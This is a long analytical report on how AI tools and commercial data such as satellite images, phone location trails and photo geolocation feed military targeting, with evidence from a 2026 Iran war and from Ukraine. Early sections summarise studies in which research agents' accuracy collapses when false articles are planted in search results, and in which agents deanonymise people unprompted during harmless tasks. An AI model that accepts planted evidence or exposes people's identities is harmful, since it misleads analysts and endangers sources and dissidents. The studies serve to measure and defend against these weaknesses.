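Research agents, which search for longer and write a full report, had similar problems in late 2025. The Decoder reported that the best system scored 51 out of 100 on a set of 100 complex tasks, and that nearly 66 per cent of the citations from OpenAI's o3 Deep Research were correct. Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt* also objects that a chatbot's answer changes with the wording and language of the question. Open-source investigators rely on methods that others can repeat with the same result.

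### False evidence and whole investigations

Agents become much less accurate when somebody plants false information, which is a serious weakness in wartime. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) placed one false article at the top of the search results in an artificial internet of thousands of truthful articles. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 per cent, even though it could run unlimited searches. The accuracy of people using the same search tool fell only from 98 to 93 per cent.

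A more recent model had the same weakness. In the tests for *DRNOISE* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.4 answered 81.7 per cent of questions correctly with clean evidence and 15.7 per cent with misleading evidence. It also searched less when the evidence was misleading, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. A general instruction to verify the evidence raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 28 out of 100. Two stronger measures raised it to 67 and 64, so the weakness may be largely fixable.

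Copied reports can also mislead an agent. *EchoSpec* (2026) cites earlier evidence that research agents treat reworded copies of a false claim as independent sources, and finds that agents trained specifically to search make the same mistake. Such an agent would, in effect, multiply the odds by 20 for every site that repeated the fake tanker's signal. However, the study's trained agent was built on a small model and tested on general-knowledge questions, so the leading models may do better on shipping data.

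In September 2026, *How good are slop vestigators* tested twelve models on a complete investigation. Each model received the records behind a published human investigation of AI agents' activity on a wiki, and was scored on how much of the human report it could reconstruct. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 51.5 per cent. GPT-6 Astra scored 38.4 per cent, below some older models, partly because it chose the wrong findings for a report limited to 3,000 words. OpenAI's models were also much less likely than the others to attribute the activity to an AI laboratory.

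Those agents had no web access and covered only one case, so the scores do not show how well they would gather evidence themselves. A report that scores about half is still useful to an analyst who treats it as a list of leads, but it would be a poor basis for an attack, particularly if an opponent had planted some of the evidence.

### From vehicles to people

The danger to individuals comes from phone records and photographs, not from commercial satellite images, which cannot identify a person. Seen from above, a standing person covers roughly 50 by 30 cm, or about two pixels in the sharpest images on general sale.

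Commercial location data shows where phones have been. Apps and advertising systems collect it, and companies called data brokers sell it. Apple's and Google's operating systems give each phone an advertising identifier, a number that brokers use to join separate location points into one trail. Even if the trail doesn't include a name, the phone's movements between home and work can reveal its owner.

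In 2024, a group of journalists showed that they could use phone location data to follow US personnel in Germany when they left their bases. A US broker had given them a free sample of 3 billion location points from 11 million devices. They found 12,313 devices that seemed to spend time at or near at least 11 military sites in Germany, though some may have belonged to neighbours, delivery drivers or civilian staff.

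The location of a fixed base is usually public, but such data can reveal when people gather there and where they go afterwards. A month-old sample can reveal someone's routine but not where they are now, while some brokers sell phones' locations in real time, according to Sherman (2026) in *Iran War Shows Adversaries Can Exploit Big Data, Too*.

### What US Central Command reported

US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, gave the first official confirmation of such a threat in an active war zone. In written answers, it said it had received several threat reports about adversaries using commercial location data "to target or surveil" American personnel in its region. Senator Wyden (2026) and 13 other members of Congress from both parties published the answers with a letter to the Defense Department dated 28 May.

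The statement does not name the adversary, give the number of reports or mention any attack that depended on the data. Reuters (2026) noted that the command's message "offered no further specifics". "Target or surveil" could mean anything from choosing where to aim a missile to watching somebody's movements, and a threat report may describe an unconfirmed suspicion.

The lawmakers made a stronger claim. They wrote in their letter that the department had confirmed that adversaries were using the data to target personnel in war zones, and in September Wyden and Harrigan (2026) wrote that adversaries "have used" it in this way. The command's own words support only the conclusion that military staff took the threat seriously enough to pass on several reports and warn the units responsible for protecting troops. They do not establish that phone data helped to kill or injure anyone.

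According to the same answers, troops could still carry personal phones in the region, though the command restricted location features and tightened the rules on 28 February. The Straits Times' *US military turns off ad trackers on devices* (2026) reported that by September, military officials said they had disabled advertising trackers on a range of phones and computers. But Wyden and Harrigan cited reports that location data from military sites was still on sale. They suggested that trackers might still be active on some official devices, that brokers might be following phones with other information, or that the data might come from personal phones.

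### Who can exploit the data

Sherman, who runs a research firm and studies data brokers, thinks the unnamed adversary was probably Iran, because Iran was at war with the United States. He sees China and Russia as the alternatives. He infers this from motive and ability, and the command has not confirmed it.

He also argues that capable states gain most from commercial data, because using it requires storage, computing power, people who can interpret it, and a way to turn the results into decisions. Such states can also combine a phone trail with intercepted messages or reports from spies, and they have weapons that can use the resulting information. Policies designed mainly to stop hobbyists and petty criminals would therefore miss the most serious threat.

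The German case supports part of this argument. The journalists paid nothing for 3 billion points, so the main obstacle was making sense of the data rather than getting it. Cheaper models and agents reduce that work, and some firms, including Chinese ones, already combine images with ship and flight data for their customers. Both developments could narrow the gap between states and smaller groups. The officer's run was different because a newspaper needed only one public record and one satellite image. Smaller actors are more likely to benefit from single mistakes like this than from billions of phone records.

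### Placing a photograph from its content

AI models can often use what a photo shows to estimate where it was taken, even if the file contains no location. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two general-purpose models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, on 4,536 Flickr photos and 5,000 street-level pictures. The table gives the percentage of images that each model placed within a given distance of the true location.

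| Distance | Gemini, Flickr | GPT, Flickr | Gemini, street | GPT, street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 24.3 | 17.2 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 25 km | 41.0 | 29.0 | 15.7 | 11.7 |
| 200 km | 54.9 | 40.3 | 37.2 | 26.8 |
| 2,500 km | 81.8 | 71.3 | 84.6 | 77.5 |

The models did better on the Flickr photos at every distance in the table except the largest, probably because people photograph landmarks, whereas many of the street pictures show ordinary roads. The street scores at 1 km are low, but they still overstate how well the models can locate a picture from the scene, because coordinates were legible in 274 of the 5,000 pictures and a model could read them. If Gemini read them all correctly, it placed only about 1.6 per cent of the remaining pictures within 1 km.

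These results are far less accurate than a weapon needs. Gemini placed 7.5 per cent of the Flickr photos within 100 m and 0.6 per cent within 10 m. A guess accurate to within 25 km leaves a circle of nearly 2,000 square kilometres, which would cost about $24,000 to photograph at 50 cm resolution. The user also cannot tell from the location alone whether a guess is accurate. However, revealing only the correct town may still endanger a journalist in hiding.

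Earlier benchmarks probably understated the risk from general-purpose models. Jiang and colleagues found that in four of the five benchmarks they examined, 56 to 98 per cent of the test photos came from people whose other pictures were in the collections that specialised tools learned from or searched. Those tools could match a photographer's camera or habits instead of recognising the place. When the researchers removed all the test photographers' pictures from the collection, the share of Flickr photos that the best specialised tool placed within 1 km fell from 32.7 to 12.1 per cent. Part of that fall probably came from 467 test photos that were themselves in the collection. Removing only those, plus enough random pictures to make the collection equally small, lowered the share to 25.1 per cent. The two general models, which did not use the collection, rose to first and second place.

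Smaller models can also locate photos. *REVERSE* (2026) describes a model with 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary gaming computer, that used search tools to place 48.3 per cent of the photos in another benchmark within 25 km of their true location. This figure cannot be compared with Gemini's 41.0 per cent because that benchmark used different photos, which, as Jiang and colleagues point out, came from only 198 photographers.

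Newer models are not always better at geolocating photos. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes how Bellingcat repeated a test on travel photos in August 2025, two months after its first trial. Google's AI Mode came first, while GPT-5 did worse than OpenAI's earlier models. Bellingcat left out five photos it had since published, in case the models had seen them.

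Even a correct location does not show when the photographer took the picture or whether they are still there. A photograph of a bombed street posted today may be a year old, and the person who posted it may never have been there.

### Risks to civilians, journalists and dissidents

People who rely on pseudonyms are also at risk. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could link pseudonymous accounts to their owners or to the owners' other accounts. In the best result, the models found 68 per cent of the true matches at 90 per cent precision, while the best method without a language model found almost none. An agent with internet access also identified users of the technology forum Hacker News from their posts, work that would take a human investigator hours.

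Pseudonyms used to offer some protection because few people were worth hours of an investigator's time. Lermen and colleagues conclude that this protection no longer holds. Someone who criticises a government under one name and discusses work or family under another may be easiest to identify, because both accounts contain clues. The results may not apply to people who write little or deliberately keep their accounts separate.

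An agent may also identify people without being asked. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that agents sometimes identified people during harmless tasks by combining details that meant little on their own. On a well-known set of anonymous film ratings, agents identified 79.2 per cent of people from very sparse data, compared with 56.0 per cent for an older matching method. A newspaper that removed a source's name from interview notes could therefore still expose the source by asking an agent to summarise them.

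Mistakes can be as dangerous as correct answers. If a security service acted on 1,000 matches at 90 per cent precision, it would pursue 100 of the wrong people. Phone data can also mislead, since a device that spends every night near a base may belong to a soldier or to a family living across the road. The models also make convincing errors, giving a precise location and a list of supposed checks.

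The market for phone location data covers nearly everyone, including civilians. Wyden and his colleagues cite press reports that the US Defense Department bought location data from Muslim prayer apps and dating apps. A buyer could use such records to single out people by religion or private life, and few countries regulate the brokers strictly. Journalists are exposed in more ways than most people because they carry phones to places that armed forces watch, publish photographs taken there and meet people who need to stay hidden.

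## Evidence from the 2026 Iran war

MizarVision posted its labelled satellite pictures of US forces on social media, where anyone could see them for free. Iranian missiles and drones later hit several of the bases shown. Anonymous US officials say Iran used the posts to help choose targets, but their evidence is classified. The public can check what MizarVision posted and much of what Iran hit. Pictures that Iranian news agencies published also show that Iran could get detailed satellite images of the bases.

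### What MizarVision published

The table combines reports from NDTV and Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, with *US Intelligence Says Chinese Satellite Imagery of Bases Is Helping Iran* (Zwartz and Calderwood, 2026), an article for the Australian broadcaster ABC.

| Date in 2026 | What MizarVision posted |
|---|---|
| 2 February | An Iranian drone carrier, and Iranian drones in the Gulf of Oman |
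| 20 February | A first large batch, including US aircraft arriving at Ovda, an Israeli air base, and ships in the Arabian Sea |
| 24 February | Patriot air-defence systems at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia |
| 26 February | Eleven F-22 stealth fighters at Ovda |
| 27 February | Dozens of aircraft at Prince Sultan |
| By 1 March | Bases in Jordan, Kuwait, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates |
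| 13 March | A boast that Chinese satellites had photographed F-22s at an Israeli base |
| 19 March | A US carrier group in the Red Sea, with a promise to "continue tracking" |

MizarVision covered Prince Sultan Air Base at least six times in the week before the war. Iran attacked the base less than 48 hours after the 27 February post and wounded an American who later died.

MizarVision claims more than these pictures show. Its website says that it "exposed" how US carrier groups refuel, according to an April Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The website also says that the company tracked the US build-up "months in advance" of the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that it can follow US missiles being moved around Asia "in real time". Still pictures taken hours apart cannot support that last claim. A person in China's defence industry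 who knows the company's platform told the Post that it had no real-time access to US imaging sources.

Some of the tracking may not have needed satellite images. Around 20 February, MizarVision posted a map of an Australian frigate's route on the day the ship entered the Taiwan Strait. ABC described this as "real time" information in questions that the Australian Department of Defence (2026) later released. But public ship-tracking data showed the frigate entering the strait that day, so MizarVision could have copied the route from that data.

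MizarVision's reason for giving such work away is unclear. Michael Dahm, a China specialist at George Washington University's Elliott School, told ABC that free releases are "a bad business model" and that somebody might be paying for them. Advertising is a simpler explanation, since MizarVision also runs a platform for users and the posts made it famous. The Chinese state owns 5.5 per cent of the company, a small share by Chinese standards, according to another analyst who spoke to ABC. MizarVision also holds a certificate that suppliers to China's armed forces need. These links make state direction possible but do not prove it.

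### Where the images came from

MizarVision does not disclose its sources. The Post found signs of both Chinese and Western images, including some that appeared to come from Vantor and Airbus.

Vantor told the newspaper that it sells no images to Chinese entities, and that during conflicts it limits requests for images of areas where US and allied forces are operating. MizarVision could still have obtained a Vantor image through another customer. Planet Labs said that MizarVision was not a client, and that it had checked MizarVision's wartime posts and found that the images did not come from its satellites. Chinese state media had earlier reported that MizarVision used Planet's images, which may be true of older posts. Airbus did not reply.

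The most likely Chinese source is Jilin-1, Chang Guang Satellite Technology's constellation of more than 100 satellites. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute who follows these companies, told the Post it was his "understanding" that MizarVision bought many images from operators such as Jilin. His account fits MizarVision's boast on 13 March about Chinese satellites, but nobody has published a record of a purchase. China's foreign ministry told ABC only that the images came from "open-source channels" and that this was routine market practice. If Fedasiuk is right, Western companies could not have cut off the supply by refusing to sell.

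### Jing'an Technology's recording

On 2 March, Jing'an Technology, also based in Hangzhou, claimed that its software had "intercepted voice communications" from US B-2 stealth bombers and reconstructed the route of their return flight. After Chinese state media publicised the story, Jing'an removed the post and later published a version without the interception claim, saying it wanted "to lower attention".

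Experts told Kharon that the claim was almost certainly exaggerated. Aviation enthusiasts had posted the same recording on X a day before Jing'an did. B-2 crews talk by radio during take-off and landing, so a recording does not show that anyone can detect the bombers in flight. Joseph Wen, a Taiwanese researcher on China's military, thought that Jing'an had probably estimated the route from earlier operations.

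Jing'an also says that between late January and early February it compared ship and flight data to locate more than 100 US warships and dozens of military aircraft, and recorded over 100,000 movements. This claim is more believable because much of the raw data is public, but outsiders cannot check the total. Jing'an lists China's armed forces among its clients, so it has a commercial reason to exaggerate. Graham Webster, a researcher at Stanford University, told Kharon that such claims may mainly show "how urgently they want to be seen as relevant".

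### The allegation against MizarVision

On 10 March, NDTV reported that there was no confirmed evidence that Iran had used MizarVision's images. ABC published the first detailed allegation on 5 April. A source in the US Defense Intelligence Agency told reporters Zwartz and Calderwood that the Pentagon believed Iran's Revolutionary Guard was using MizarVision's posts to help target bases. A US government source in Australia separately confirmed the classified assessment.

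The source was most certain that the Revolutionary Guard was watching, saying "we know that material is being monitored". The source was less definite about the effect, saying that the posts "would have aided" Iran in deciding which targets mattered most, which sounds like a judgement about what such material could do. The article's only support for this is that Iran attacked the bases, and particular equipment at them, after MizarVision had identified them. The second source's confirmation shows only that the assessment exists. The agency may have better evidence, such as intercepted messages, but the first source did not describe any.

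ABC asked the Australian government whether it knew of US assessments finding that published images endangered lives. The Department of Defence replied that it does not comment on intelligence matters.

A follow-up article, *Chinese AI Helping Iran Target US Forces with 'Incredible Precision'* (Zwartz, 2026), quoted two analysts who thought the danger was serious, though neither had seen the assessment. Gus McLachlan, a retired Australian major general with a financial interest in a company that makes defences against drones, said that Iran might be able to target sites as small as 0.3 square metres. This figure probably comes from confusing image resolution with positional accuracy. A pixel 30 cm wide covers 0.09 square metres, and its size determines how much detail is visible, not how accurately the image is placed on the map. Even Vantor's positions can be off by several metres, and the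 weapon adds its own error.

McLachlan's other warning, that any object left in one place for 24 hours could now be vulnerable, is better founded. The estimate is reasonable, but only for a buyer with daily images, quick analysis and missiles ready to fire.

### Allegations of direct supply

The US State Department made its accusations public on 8 May, when it imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies over satellite images. US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) accuses each company of something different:

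| Company | What the State Department alleges |
|---|---|
| MizarVision | Published open-source images detailing US military activity |
| The Earth Eye | Provided satellite images to Iran during the war |
| Chang Guang | Collected images of US and allied military sites to support Iranian requests |

In its entry for MizarVision, the State Department describes only publication, which nobody disputes. It does not say there that the company dealt with Iran or that Iran used its posts, although it applied a legal provision covering assistance "provided to Iran". The other two entries describe direct help. The charge against Chang Guang is especially serious because taking pictures on request would give Iran recent images of places it had chosen, whereas readers of MizarVision's posts see only what the company decides to show. The department also says that Chang Guang had earlier supplied images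 to the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. It published no orders, payments or images to support any of these charges.

If Chang Guang did supply Iran, MizarVision's posts matter less, because Iran could have obtained newer pictures from the operator that probably supplied MizarVision and had its own analysts label them.

On 17 July, Iranian ballistic missiles struck housing at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan, killing three American soldiers and wounding four. In September, US officials told The Wall Street Journal that Iran had obtained high-resolution images from Chinese sources both before and after the strike, according to Ynet's *Iran obtained Chinese satellite images before deadly strike on US troops* (2026). The officials called this the clearest evidence so far that Chinese support had led to American deaths.

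This allegation is more specific than ABC's because it ties images to a date, a base and a result. But the officials did not name the suppliers, so the report does not implicate MizarVision, The Earth Eye or Chang Guang. They also did not accuse the Chinese government of direct involvement. Beijing rejected the allegation and demanded evidence. Analysts and former officials told the Journal that the images were probably only part of Iran's intelligence, since it also had spies, its own satellites and help from Russia.

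Two weeks later, CNN reported a broader US assessment. According to an extract in Political Wire's *Chinese Intelligence Aiding Iran’s Targeting of U.S. Sites* (2026), images and other support from Chinese groups had contributed to a "dramatic improvement" in Iranian targeting over several months. According to Gültekin Karahacıoğlu's *CNN* (2026), an article for Turkey's Anadolu agency, CNN's sources said the data had made the July attack possible and improved Iran's ability to track ships in the Strait of Hormuz. The data helped Iran time launches according to a ship's position, even with fairly simple drones that can't be redirected in flight.

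The claim about ships is more relevant to the value of outside data than the claims about bases, because better attacks on moving ships would suggest that Iran was receiving frequent updates. The sources did not say how much of the data came from satellites and how much from transponders or other sensors. They also credited Russian help and Iran's growing experience, and said the extent of China's contribution was hard to determine. They did not know whether Beijing had ordered the support or merely tolerated it.

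### Russian satellites

Reports of Russian help began in the first weeks of the war, before ABC's article about MizarVision. In April, Ynet's *Russian satellites helped Iran target US and regional sites* (2026) carried a Reuters report on a Ukrainian intelligence assessment. According to the assessment, Russian satellites had made at least 24 surveys across 11 countries, and Moscow had shared the images with Tehran. Ukraine watches Russian satellites closely because it is at war with Russia, but the war also gives it an interest in turning Washington against Moscow. In July, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy again accused Russia of helping Iran with satellite images of US bases, according to CBS News' *Zelenskyy accuses Russia of assisting Iran with satellite imagery of U.S. bases* (2026).

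CNN then examined the 27 March attack on Prince Sultan, which injured 12 American soldiers and destroyed an E-3, a large radar aircraft. Two US officials told CNN that Russian satellites had played a "vital role", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly used Russian satellites to target US bases in Middle East*. *Αποκάλυψη CNN* (2026), a summary by the Greek broadcaster Skai.gr, reports that CNN also studied orbit data and found that 14 Russian satellites had passed over the base two days before the strike.

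The orbit data is weaker evidence than the officials' statements. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth about 15 times a day and pass over most places regularly, whether or not anyone plans an attack. Fourteen passes would be significant if the usual number were three, but not if it were 13. A pass also does not prove that the satellite took a picture or that Russia gave it to Iran.

The same problem affects a larger study of attacks on Saudi Arabia by Iran's allies. *Russian satellites help Iran's allies strike Saudi, say data and officials* (El Deeb and Magdy, 2026), an Associated Press report, covers attacks that included a precise strike on the pumping stations of Saudi Arabia's most important oil pipeline. AURORAH, a Geneva company, compared Russian satellite activity with 40 attacks and found satellites active near the sites. But the company said it had not intercepted any transfer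 of intelligence to Iran or its allies (EconoTimes, *Russian Satellite Activity Near Saudi Attacks Does Not Prove Data Sharing*, 2026).

When reporters asked whether adversaries were sharing intelligence with Tehran, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said on the record that they were doing "some things" to provide information that they shouldn't, and added that "ultimately we move things around". He did not name a country or describe the information.

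### The damage and its precision

The most careful public count of the early damage is in a Washington Post article, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026). It found at least 228 damaged or destroyed items (217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment) at 15 US military sites, based on images from the start of the war to 14 April.

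Planet and Vantor were restricting images of the region, so the reporters relied mainly on pictures published by Iranian state-affiliated news agencies. They identified the locations shown in 128 of these and checked them against images from the European Union's Sentinel-2 satellite and, where possible, from Planet. They confirmed 109 and left out the other 19 because the comparison was inconclusive. None of the pictures showed signs of manipulation. A separate search of Planet's images added ten structures that the Iranian pictures did not show.

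The reporters probably undercounted the damage. Where they had no high-resolution image of their own, they counted one structure even if the Iranian image appeared to show several hits. They also excluded sites that US forces do not run. More than half of the damage was at four places: the US Navy's headquarters in Bahrain and three bases in Kuwait.

Ynet's *First the radars, then the rest* (2026) reports a later Associated Press count, covering a longer period, of more than 115 strikes that damaged or destroyed structures at 26 sites through August. This is consistent with the Post's figure because the AP counted strikes, and one strike can damage several buildings.

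Mark Cancian, a retired US Marine colonel who reviewed the Iranian pictures for the Post, called the attacks precise and said there were "no random craters indicating misses". The large number of confirmed hits supports his view, since stray missiles would rarely hit so many useful buildings. But Iranian agencies chose which pictures to release, and they had little reason to publish pictures of empty craters. Most small craters would not be visible at Sentinel-2's 10 m resolution either. The pictures also exclude weapons that US and allied forces shot down, so they cannot show what share of Iran's missiles and drones reached their targets.

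A hit also does not always mean that Iran knew what it was attacking. To save interceptors, US forces sometimes let a missile through if it is heading for something unimportant. Cancian thought commanders might have made emptied parts of bases look occupied. Some strikes may have landed after the troops left. A US military spokesperson disputed that the damage was extensive, but gave no details.

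Precise strikes show that Iran had accurate target positions and weapons, but not where the positions came from. A picture taken years earlier would have been enough to locate a hangar or a fuel depot. Kelly Grieco, an analyst at the Stimson Center, a US think tank, told the Post that war planners had underestimated how much targeting intelligence Iran had collected on fixed sites in advance.

The Iranian pictures do show that somebody was supplying Iran with detailed images of US bases throughout the first weeks of the war, and Iran published more within three days of the July attack. They show only that Iran had access to images taken after the strikes, but a supplier that could photograph a damaged base could usually have photographed it beforehand too.

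### Other ways Iran could have known

The bases had operated openly for years. In *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran*, Vandermeersch (2026) examined four of the largest for Bellingcat and found dozens of labels on Google Maps for headquarters, accommodation, gyms and fuel points. Users had added photographs and reviews, and the US military had published its own pictures. Iranian strikes destroyed some of the labelled buildings. Experts told Vandermeersch that this information could have helped Iran see where people gathered, but that Iran would have had other sources too.

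A label on a free map costs even less than a search with a detector, and a soldier who works in the building is more likely than software to identify it correctly. For fixed buildings, satellite images add little to these labels beyond confirming that the buildings are still there.

Iran also has a high-resolution satellite, Khayyam, which Russian companies built and Russia launched in 2022. Its published images suggest a resolution of about 0.7 m, according to The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury*. That is sharp enough to show aircraft on an apron. The article calls it "highly likely" that Iran used Khayyam for targeting, but gives no direct evidence. One satellite can photograph a given base far less often than a large constellation can, so outside suppliers would still have been useful. Fedasiuk similarly told Zwartz that Iran lacked "robust access"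 to satellites.

The attacks on mobile equipment are harder to explain by older knowledge, because an attacker needs fairly recent information to find equipment that moves. In the first two days of the war, Iran hit portable radars at Prince Sultan and Muwaffaq Salti, according to the Associated Press investigation in Ynet. MizarVision had labelled air-defence systems at Prince Sultan on 24 February, so its posts could have helped. The information could also have come from an informant near the base or from images supplied by Chang Guang, Khayyam or a Russian satellite.

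The E-3 destroyed on 27 March is a similar case. MizarVision had counted seven E-3s at the base a month earlier, and satellite pictures suggested to the Post that the destroyed aircraft had repeatedly parked in the same unprotected spot. CNN's report said that such a precise strike would be impossible without Russian help, but anyone who noticed this pattern could have aimed at the spot without a picture from that day. A recent picture would still have raised the chance of finding the aircraft there.

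### Why a post before a strike proves little

MizarVision posted pictures of so many US bases that Iran could hardly have attacked US forces without hitting places it had covered, so the overlap is weak evidence that Iran used the pictures. Suppose a guidebook lists 19 of a town's 20 hotels, and burglars rob ten hotels, all of them listed. This was certain to happen if the burglars chose from the guidebook, but it also had a 50 per cent chance of happening if they chose at random. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, which means the evidence only doubles the odds that they used the guidebook.

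The Defense Intelligence Agency source had a somewhat better argument: Iran hit specific equipment that the posts had identified. But an attacker planning more missile strikes will normally want to destroy radars and air defences first, whoever has labelled them. To test the argument, researchers would need a list of everything MizarVision labelled or left out, to compare how often Iran hit comparable items in each group.

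An attack that repeated one of MizarVision's mistakes would be far stronger evidence that the attackers had used its work. They might, for example, have hit something that the company had mislabelled, or an empty spot where only its picture showed an aircraft. ABC's sources gave no example of this kind.

Specialists have therefore drawn different conclusions from the same posts. The Post reported in April that US officials and intelligence experts were divided over whether the Chinese firms' tools were a real threat. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suggested that the publicity might be a response to pressure on Chinese intelligence, which the US operation against Maduro had caught by surprise. That surprise is hard to reconcile with MizarVision's claim to have followed the build-up for months, though it is easier to see forces gather than to predict what they will do.

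### What software MizarVision used

No public evidence confirms that MizarVision used an open-vocabulary detector. NDTV mentions "artificial intelligence models" that identify military equipment automatically, and Zwartz and Calderwood describe an AI tool that tags forces over large areas. Neither source names a model or explains how the company trained it.

The finished labels don't show which method MizarVision used. A closed-set detector trained on military aircraft could produce a box marked "F-22", but a person could also add one with a drawing program. The precise type names make a specialised detector or human checking more likely than a search by text prompt alone, because that kind of search did badly on military aircraft types in the tests described earlier. MizarVision may also have combined several methods.

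Readers cannot judge the software's accuracy from the posts either. A company choosing pictures for social media can leave out false alarms, and readers cannot count the aircraft the software missed. Measuring precision and recall would require the software's full output and a reliable record of what was on the ground.

Automation may not have mattered much for these posts. Ten sites of 25 square kilometres each, photographed at 50 cm, would fill 1,000 tiles of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. At 10 seconds a tile, one person could look through them all in less than three hours, though naming every aircraft would take longer. The posts mainly required recent images of known places. The war therefore offers little evidence about finding unknown objects across a large area, the task for which detectors save the most labour.

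### The Maven Smart System

US forces used far more AI than these posts show any Chinese company using. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, software from the US company Palantir that combines information about enemy positions and helps commanders choose targets and weapons. According to the White House, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, about 340 a day.

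Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources. Much of this material comes from military sensors and is not sold publicly. Language models also helped generate and rank lists of targets. Anthropic's Claude did this from late 2024, and the Pentagon has since recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to replace it. The number of targets therefore does not measure what someone could achieve with commercial images and a public detector. It also counts attacks rather than correct identifications.

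Even with these sources, US forces mistakenly destroyed a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February. The missile killed more than 170 people, most of them children. US officials told The New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible. According to a preliminary military assessment, intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long ago become a school. The difficulty was knowing the building's current use, rather than detecting it. It is unclear whether AI contributed, and officials thought human error was more likely.

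### Grading the claims

In the table, "documented" means outsiders have checked the claim against published material. "Officially alleged" means named or anonymous officials have made the claim without publishing their evidence. "Inferred" means someone has reached the claim by reasoning from timing, ability or results.

| Claim | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| MizarVision published labelled images of US forces before and during the war | Documented | The posts |
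| MizarVision bought images from the Jilin satellites | Inferred | An analyst's understanding and the company's boast about Chinese satellites |
| Iran monitored and used MizarVision's posts | Officially alleged | Two anonymous US sources |
| A MizarVision post led to a particular strike | Inferred | The order of events |
| The Earth Eye and Chang Guang helped Iran directly | Officially alleged | The State Department |
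| Iran had Chinese-sourced images before the July attack in Jordan | Officially alleged | Anonymous US officials |
| Russia gave Iran satellite images | Officially alleged | US and Ukrainian officials; orbit data is consistent with it |
| Iran could get detailed images of US bases after its strikes | Documented | 109 published pictures that reporters confirmed |
| Iran damaged at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment by mid-April | Documented | The Washington Post's count |
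| Iran's strikes were generally precise | Inferred | Pictures that mostly show hits |

Jing'an's claim to have intercepted the B-2 crews earns none of these grades, because the recording was already public when the company posted it.

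## Evidence from Ukraine, Yemen and other conflicts

Ukraine's armed forces openly use commercial satellite images to find targets, and reporters have described particular strikes that followed. The evidence that Russia, the Houthis and other groups have done the same is much weaker. Most of it is accusations by their opponents or order records that omit the buyer's name.

### How Ukraine uses commercial images

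Until recently, Ukraine had too few satellite images to share with front-line units. Allied governments and companies supplied some even before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, but only senior commanders saw them, according to Censor.NET's *Ukraine is able to locate and destroy targets more quickly in war*, which summarizes an August 2026 New York Times article. In 2025 an image could still take several days to reach the front. Delivery now usually takes up to a few hours, and sometimes only 15 minutes.

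Other governments controlled much of Ukraine's supply of satellite imagery. Arab News reported that Washington suspended Ukrainian accounts in a US image-sharing programme in March 2025. Maxar (2025), now called Vantor, responded that Ukraine was not its direct customer.

*Ukraina turi slaptą pranašumą prieš Rusiją* (Schwirtz, 2026), a Lithuanian version of the New York Times article, opens with Russian drone operators who had gone to bed in a village house with their white car parked in the yard. A car that stays put overnight can be located from a picture a few hours old, but probably not from one several days old.

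Ukraine also gets radar images through a crowdfunded project. In 2022 the Serhiy Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity, arranged access to a satellite run by the Finnish company ICEYE and to images from the company's others. By May 2026 the project had supplied more than 5,900 images, according to UNITED24 Media's *How a Crowdfunded Ukrainian Satellite Became a Nightmare for Russia’s War Machine*. That is an average of four or five a day, few enough for people to examine without a detector. Ukraine's military intelligence agency said it used the images to find and strike air defences, aircraft, fuel depots and ships, and to check the results. The agency also credited the satellite with a share of Russia's "multi-billion-dollar losses", but it has an incentive to praise a project that donors paid for.

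Khomenko's *Ukraine Sends Satellite Intelligence Straight to Soldiers' Phones, Bypassing HQ* summarises a Wall Street Journal report of June 2026, which gives the most detailed accounts of individual strikes. Ukrainian units had spent six months testing a system that sends Vantor's satellite images to their phones and laptops about 15 minutes after they are taken. One unit had picked up electronic signals from a wooded area, but leaves blocked its drones' view. Satellite images showed the outlines of armoured vehicles under the trees. The unit watched the site for several days, concluded that it was a command post and attacked it with drones.

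In the other case, analysts compared new images of a former farm site with images from before the invasion and noticed changes and fresh vehicle tracks. Further investigation suggested that Russian forces were storing ammunition there. Ukrainian drones later struck the site.

These accounts are the strongest evidence linking commercial images to attacks in the conflicts considered here, because they connect particular images to particular targets. In one case, electronic signals had narrowed the search, and in the other, people compared the pictures. Neither case began with software searching a wide area for an object. Khomenko names no detection software, although NDTV's summary of the same report mentions software that helps troops investigate targets in detail.

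According to Khomenko, the system cut the time needed to identify and strike a target by nearly 90 per cent. Much of that saving probably comes from skipping a central review in Kyiv that could take hours or days. According to Censor.NET, units still need a commander's approval to strike. Faster delivery also saves less time when a unit chooses to watch a place for days, as one did with the command post.

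### Automated recognition in drone video

Avengers, the automated recognition software that Ukraine has described most fully, analyses video from drones and fixed cameras, not satellite images. It detects 12,000 vehicles and other pieces of equipment a week, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, says the ministry also reports that Avengers identifies 70 per cent of the enemy equipment visible in the video it processes and takes about 2.2 seconds to detect each item. The 70 per cent figure measures recall. Without a figure for precision, the share of detections that are correct, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 12,000 weekly detections are wrong.

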